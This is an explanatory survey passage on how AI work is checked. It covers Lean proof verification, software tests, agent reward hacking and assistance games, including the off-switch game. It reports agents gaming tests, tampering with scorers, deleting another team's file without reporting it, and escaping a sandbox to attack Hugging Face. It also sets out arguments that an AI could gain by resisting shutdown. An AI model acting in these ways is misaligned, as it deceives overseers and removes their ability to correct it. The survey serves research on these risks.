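| A computer can run it | Yes | Yes | Only after the event |
| Covers everything that counts | Only what the formal statement expresses | Only the cases in the tests | Rarely |
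| Doesn't change | Almost never changes | Changes when someone edits the tests | Business aims often change |
| Cheap to repeat | Yes | Yes, unless the agent has damaged something | No |

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its core program, the kernel, checks every proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes this check establishes its statement without anyone having to read the proof. Lean therefore gives mathematics a test for success similar to the rule for checkmate in chess.

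Lean's proof checking has a few loopholes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how someone who doesn't yet have a proof can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. People can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. An overseer can run a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including a leftover "sorry". *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) reports that, for its main results, the command listed only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

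The checker can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, an error that can let the checker accept a false statement. Checking can also take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory while checking it, so Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores.

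### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's learning method to proofs in Lean. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a step of the proof. Lean computes what is left after each step, and the attempt succeeds when nothing is left. A network guides the search, and training improves the network using the proofs the search finds.

Chess engines create their own training games, but a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, which gave AlphaProof some 80 million formal problems. For a particularly hard problem, AlphaProof also trained on variants of that problem alone. A bad translation does little harm in training, because proving the wrong statement is still practice, but it matters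 when someone wants the answer to a particular question.

AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic's later system Aristotle, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level in 2025, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) reports that AxiomProver scored 42 out of 42 in 2026 with formal proofs in Lean.

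Every finished chess game has a result, but a failed search for a proof in Lean doesn't show that the statement is false. Only a proof of its negation would show that. If a prover's value estimate gives a problem a 70 percent chance of success, an overseer can test the figure only after setting a limit, such as one hour of search. The figure is then the chance that the system will find a proof in that hour, not the chance that the theorem is true.

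### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean cannot check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof of it.

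A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author fixed the problem with zero but added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *cⁿ* is smaller than *aⁿ* alone, so the equation can never hold. The statement is true and easy to prove, so Lean would accept a beginner's proof of what looks like a famous theorem.

Reading the statement may take a long time. Lean's main library lacks many of the definitions that advanced mathematics needs, so a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 extra lines of code. The company Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the group definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that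 Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, since a false theorem has no proof, but much weaker evidence against errors that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the theorems it released in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

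Translating a formal statement back into English can reveal such differences. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translated each Lean statement into literal English, with instructions to keep any errors, and another compared the translation with the original conjecture. This is much quicker than reading the code, but both models may misunderstand a definition in the same way.

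Even after a computer has checked a proof, people can still have much to check, as OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory shows. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, so the hard part was determining whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

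The committee checked the definitions and the problem statement against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version against the informal one, as Douglas and colleagues described in an earlier statement. It found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

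A weak test can accept a false claim, as a simpler case shows. Suppose someone claims to have found a prime number above 100 but proves only that the number is odd and above 100. The number 101 passes this test, but so does 105, which is divisible by 5. The claim may well be true, but somebody has to test for divisors to find out.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a failing that no proof checker tests for. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee released the Lean proof on 10 November, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Two weeks is quick for a result this important, but far longer than a chess program needs to recognize checkmate.

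### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are usually much weaker than Lean because they check a program on a few inputs instead of proving something about all of them. Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill as evenly as possible, in whole cents. Two tests check that 900 cents split among three people gives 300 each and that 1,000 cents split among four gives 250 each. The table shows three functions that pass both.

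| Function | 900 among 3 | 1,000 among 4 | 1,000 among 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides, then hands out the leftover cents | 300 each | 250 each | 334, 333, 333 |
| Divides and drops the leftover cents | 300 each | 250 each | 333 each, one cent missing |
| Answers 300 if the bill is 900, otherwise 250 | 300 each | 250 each | 250 each, 250 cents missing |

The second function contains an honest mistake, and the third is a cheat written to pass the tests. Both get the same test results as the first.

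A better test would be a consistency check that generates random bills and confirms that the shares add up to the total. If a function fails on a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that it passes *k* random tests is

$$(1-p)^k$$

With three people, the second function fails whenever the total is not divisible by three, which is two times in three, so it has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing ten tests. But a function that fails on 1 percent of inputs would still pass 100 tests 37 percent of the time.

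More tests of this kind would not determine who should pay the odd cent, because someone has to choose a rule before anyone can test for it. The first function charges the cent to whoever comes first on the list, but the user might prefer to charge the person who ordered the most.

### How often agents cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is difficult to measure because people and language models often misjudge whether an agent has cheated. Efroni therefore planted possible cheats in coding tasks so that a program could detect when an agent used one. This works well for the planted cheats, but an agent may find others.

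The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

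| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The much larger difference between 1 and 60 percent shows that developers can make cheating much rarer, at least in situations like these. The best models' low rates apply to ordinary use only to the extent that the 25 scenarios represent it.

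Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't get into models' training data. An agent that can read a software test knows exactly which cases it has to get right, whereas knowing the rule for checkmate doesn't help anyone fake one. Overseers of software agents therefore have to give up some of the openness that makes game results easy to trust, because outsiders cannot rerun a secret test.

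*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured cheating in groups, using 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents from six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. An agent might take that instruction to mean that the user only wants the tests to pass. But among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Rejecting a bad solution is therefore not enough to prevent cheating if other agents can still read it.

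An agent may also be able to interfere with the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. AlphaZero could not have done this, because moving a piece never changes the rule that decides who won.

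### Results that arrive late or only once

A forecast of next year's sales has a clear outcome, but the overseer has to wait for it. Suppose an agent makes 20 forecasts a year, each with a stated chance of 70 percent. After one year, the standard error of the share that came true is about 10 percentage points, so the overseer could easily mistake an agent that is right 60 percent of the time for one that is right 70 percent. Halving the standard error to 5 points takes 84 forecasts, or just over four years. By then the company has probably replaced the agent. The wait may be even longer, because one recession can make many forecasts wrong at once.

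Consistency checks still work here, and they take minutes. An overseer can also test the agent on past events, but only on events that the agent's training data did not cover.

Business decisions are harder to check because most happen only once. If a company closes a factory on an agent's advice and its profits rise, nobody can rerun the year with the factory open. A company with many similar branches can do better. Suppose it has 200 shops, and lets the agent set prices in 100 of them, chosen at random. If profits vary between shops with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

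$$10\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 1.4\%$$

A 3 percent gain would probably show up within a quarter. But the trial measures only that quarter's profit, which an agent could raise by charging loyal customers so much that they leave the following year.

Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider the view that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask what prevents testing drugs by computer simulation. A simulated trial could return an answer in hours, but it would replace patients' results with a model's predictions. An agent that searched through enough drugs could then over-optimize for the simulation and find one that works only there.

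### Whether skill at checkable tasks transfers

Developers can train agents on millions of tasks that a computer can check, but on far fewer that need an expert's judgment. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. The opposing view is that agents trained on checkable tasks learn general skills, such as planning and noticing their own mistakes, that they can also use on work no program can score.

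*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for the gap. The study gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days to work on them, and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

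The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the model budget. Repeating one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

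These failures concern judgment, such as knowing when a question has a good enough answer, and tasks with an automatic score rarely require that. However, the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The study is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but it can't show whether the gap is growing because it measured the gap only once.

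The case for transfer rests partly on papers that have passed blind peer review. One of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and a paper by another system, Zochi, got into a major conference with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues reply that peer review is a poor measure. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one acceptance.

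Mathematics offers better but still limited evidence of transfer. Provers that started with competition problems have since formalized solutions to open research problems, and OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof required a long construction that nobody could have scored step by step. Training on checkable results can therefore produce inventive work when the final product is also checkable. But the committee found fault with the strength of OpenAI's formal theorem and the credit OpenAI gave to others, neither of which Lean checks.

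Agents can carry habits, as well as skills, from one task to another. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. An agent that does well on checkable tasks may therefore carry a habit of satisfying the check into open-ended tasks, where an overseer is less likely to notice it.

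Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the research test regularly with newer models, which could show whether the gap is widening or closing. Progress will be slow because experts on each question need days to grade a single paper.

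## Agents that plan while uncertain of the objective

A household robot with a learned reward model normally plans as if that model were right. It picks whatever action scores highest, even if its makers doubt whether the household wants old newspapers kept. If they instead gave it several possible objectives, with a probability for each, and had it plan with those probabilities, it would sometimes have a reason to ask what the household wants.

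The usual framework for this is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal θ that determines it. Together they try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where *a^H* is the person's action, *a^R* is the assistant's, and γ is the discount factor. The assistant starts with a probability for each goal and updates it as the person acts. Unlike an agent whose reward model learned from judges' comparisons, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because approval is only evidence about the goal.

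Suppose the robot finds a stack of newspapers. Throwing them out is worth 10 if the owner wants them gone and −40 if not, and leaving them is worth 0. Asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts the owner, who then answers truthfully. If *p* is the probability that the owner wants them gone, then on average throwing them out is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) and asking is worth 10*p* − 1.

| *p* | Throw out | Leave | Ask |
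|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −37.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.70 | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 0 | 8.9 |

Asking is best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.975. A robot that merged the two goals into one average reward would throw out the newspapers at *p* = 0.9. It would never ask, because no answer could change its reward.

### When a robot has reason to allow its own shutdown

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, and it is unsure of *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch. If the person presses it exactly when *U* is negative, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

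$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For the newspapers at *p* = 0.9, waiting is worth 9 and acting at once is worth 5, so Δ is 4. At *p* = 0.999, Δ is only 0.04.

With so little to gain from waiting, a small chance of human error can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time. At *p* = 0.9, waiting is still worth 8.35. At *p* = 0.99, it is worth about 9.39, while acting at once is worth 9.5, so the robot would bypass the owner. People would sometimes want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

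When the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore benefits from waiting when it is uncertain and the person is more likely to allow an action that is worth more.

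Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty about the objective matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. The loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

### AlphaZero with a hidden goal

Planning in an assistance game is hard because the assistant has to consider how each future action might change the probabilities it assigns to possible goals. Earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Players place and break blocks on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 spaces. The person can see the blueprint of a house, but the assistant cannot. Each action by either player that brings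 the structure closer to the blueprint earns 1 point, and each that takes it further away loses 1.

AlphaZero's search would not work here unchanged, because it requires information about what each move leads to and who won. In this game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero keeps AlphaZero's policy and value outputs and adds two more. One gives the probability of each block type at each place in the blueprint, and the other predicts the person's next action.

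In each step of the search, the program selects an assistant action by AlphaZero's kind of formula and draws an action for the person at random from the network's predictions. It then averages the reward over the possible goals:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

where *h′* is the history of play after both actions. Suppose the network gives a 70 percent chance that an empty space should hold a wooden block and a 30 percent chance that it should stay empty. Placing the block has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. At 40 percent, the expected reward would be −0.2.

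Each node in this tree is a history instead of a position. When the search simulates the person placing a block, the goal probabilities change for the rest of that simulation. The search can therefore find that it is better to wait for the person's next block before building. A version of the network without memory of earlier moves gave almost no help.

The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated person trained to imitate recorded players. They compared the assistant with one trained using PPO, a standard method that learns actions directly from reward, without search.

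| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best tuned version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers think PPO failed because it had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best tuned version was rewarded only for its own actions. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

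Sixteen people then built houses with a version of AssistanceZero that had trained with a better simulated person. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a program trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation program and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them. It could learn this way safely because a misplaced block is easy to remove.

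### Reading the predicted goal

An overseer can display the house that AssistanceZero predicts and watch the prediction change after each action. If the assistant builds a wall too high, the display shows whether it had predicted a high wall. The overseer can also test calibration, as with Go engines, by checking whether about 70 percent of the places where the network gives wood a 70 percent chance hold wood in the blueprint.

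This test is possible because the experimenters chose the blueprint, which they also used to train the goal prediction and compute the reward. A household has no such blueprint, so the robot's owner could only read its predicted goal and correct any mistakes they noticed.

Another result makes the goal prediction less useful for oversight. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and let the policy network choose every action, the assistant did just as well. A developer might turn off the search to save computation. The network would still predict the goal, but the prediction would no longer guide the actions, just as the Crafter agent's value network did not choose its moves.

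### When the assistant misjudges people

An assistant learns the goal from what the person does, so it needs a model of how people act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much can go wrong with only two possible goals. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will place one more each, with the person going first. The goal is either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

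Suppose the robot starts with a probability *b* for shape A and assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone building A would always place a block at the side, but someone building B would do so half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for A becomes

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the person wants B and puts its own block at the side. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, a person who wants A can't get it, whatever they do.

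The proposed solution is a robot that treats the person's action as a deliberate signal. A person who wants B and understands the robot will place a block on top, which leaves no doubt, so the robot can infer A from a block at the side. It builds the right shape whatever probabilities it started with, and the person gives up nothing by signalling.

This depends on people signalling. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and people who want B still choose between the two moves at random. The signal-reading robot will mistake half of them for people who want A and build the wrong shape 40 percent of the time. The simpler robot is wrong only for the 20 percent who want A. The signal-reading robot makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of the people who want B are signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is wrong,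 because it responds more to what they do. People could also learn the signals, whereas nothing they could learn would help with the simpler robot.

In the Minecraft experiments, the choice of human model affected how well the assistants performed. Two of the eight simulated people had learned purely to maximize reward. They finished 99 to 100 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people, and assistants trained with them did worst. Assistants did best when trained with simulated people that combined imitation with search. Researchers could find this out because they had recordings of people building known houses. In a household, they would have to infer both the goal and people's habits from the same behaviour. An owner who leaves medicine on the counter may want it there or may have forgotten to put it away.

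### When the right goal is missing

Updating on evidence only moves probability between goals that the robot already considers. Suppose it considers two goals. Both involve clearing the counter, but one keeps the newspapers and the other throws them out. The owner then pulls the medicine back out of the bin bag. If this action is equally unlikely under both goals, the probabilities don't change, and the robot treats the action as a random mistake.

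Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single wrong sign makes a robot ignore what a person tells it. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has written 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is below zero.

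A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from continuing. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. But this works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to avoid it:

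- A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut itself down, so it does nothing useful.
- A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain.

Carey advises making shutdown depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that people have verified, rather than on the whole set of goals and probabilities being right.

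One possible fix is for the robot to stop when none of the goals it considers explains what the person does. In one proposal that Carey discusses, the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model predicts the person's instructions. Carey argues that a robot protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others. Considering a wider set of goals also helps. In Minecraft, the set included every arrangement of blocks, so it always contained the right house. But it left out wishes about anything else, such as a player's wish to build the roof without help.

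### When the assistant has learned all it can

An agent that defers to people because it is uncertain of its objective may stop deferring if it expects to resolve that uncertainty. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay on an AI safety reference site, works through a case with three possible goals. When people move to shut the AI down while it is pursuing one of them, the AI concludes that one of the other two must be right. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 0.4 whichever of them is right. People know the right goal and could reach 0.7 by themselves, while an AI that knew the right goal would reach 1. Shutting down is then better than pursuing the compromise.

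But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the goal, and then pursue it. If it expects to find the right goal with probability *q* and to score 0 otherwise, this option is worth *q*, which is better than shutting down if *q* is above 0.7. The AI would then have a reason to resist shutdown even while uncertain of the goal. Designers might try to prevent this by making it believe that it could never learn the goal by watching people, but then it would also have no reason to expect people to pursue the right goal after shutting it down.

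Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their result, because in their game the robot can learn only from the off switch. If the household robot could lock the owner out and learn the answer from old messages, it would expect 9 from the newspapers at *p* = 0.9, compared with 8.35 from waiting for an owner who errs 5 percent of the time.

Defenders of assistance games reply that if the AI's set of possible goals includes the right one and it learns well, resisting shutdown really does serve people better. They argue that the objection depends on a missing goal or a faulty way of learning, which would be dangerous in almost any design. The critics accept much of this, but point out that an off switch is meant for those cases. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe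 with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so once it learns that, it has no reason to listen to anyone.

The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can write goals and a way of learning that lead to the right answer. As of 2017, according to Arbital, no known formal proposal had survived criticism. Some researchers think uncertainty could still be useful as a stopgap, because real agents may have much left to learn for a long time. A readable probability would help an overseer see when deference was about to end. In the newspaper example, the robot stops asking at 0.975. Its developers could require it to ask before throwing anything out, which at *p* = 0.99 would reduce utility by an average of 0.6 per decision. Like Carey's hard-coded shutdown, such a rule would work only if the robot could not get around it.

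### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in assistance games, where the actions would be messages and the hidden goals would be written task descriptions. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) studies an assistant in a similar setting. The assistant's reward covers the whole conversation, combining task success with a penalty for the number of turns and the length of messages.

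*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the same idea to existing models without further training. In its method, REVOIR, a language model writes several plain-language guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a question under different guesses and estimates how much better it could act after each answer. It asks the question only if the estimated gain over acting now is larger than a penalty for taking the user's time.

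REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the model had examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, as the theory recommends, while the other methods asked more. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think did not have the same benefit, and the model generally asked for less clarification.

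An overseer can read REVOIR's guesses directly and, in these tests, compare them with the hidden preferences. But REVOIR makes only a few guesses, so the right one may be missing, and it looks only one question ahead. On the ambiguous questions, it also relied on a language model to score how well each answer would satisfy each guess, and those scores could be wrong.

The users in both tests were language models too. Human annotators who checked the simulated user in the question test agreed with 72 of its 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard tests with real users as an important next step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) approaches the problem of modelling people more theoretically. It gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to both learn to cooperate over repeated interactions, but real people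 may not learn the way these methods prescribe.
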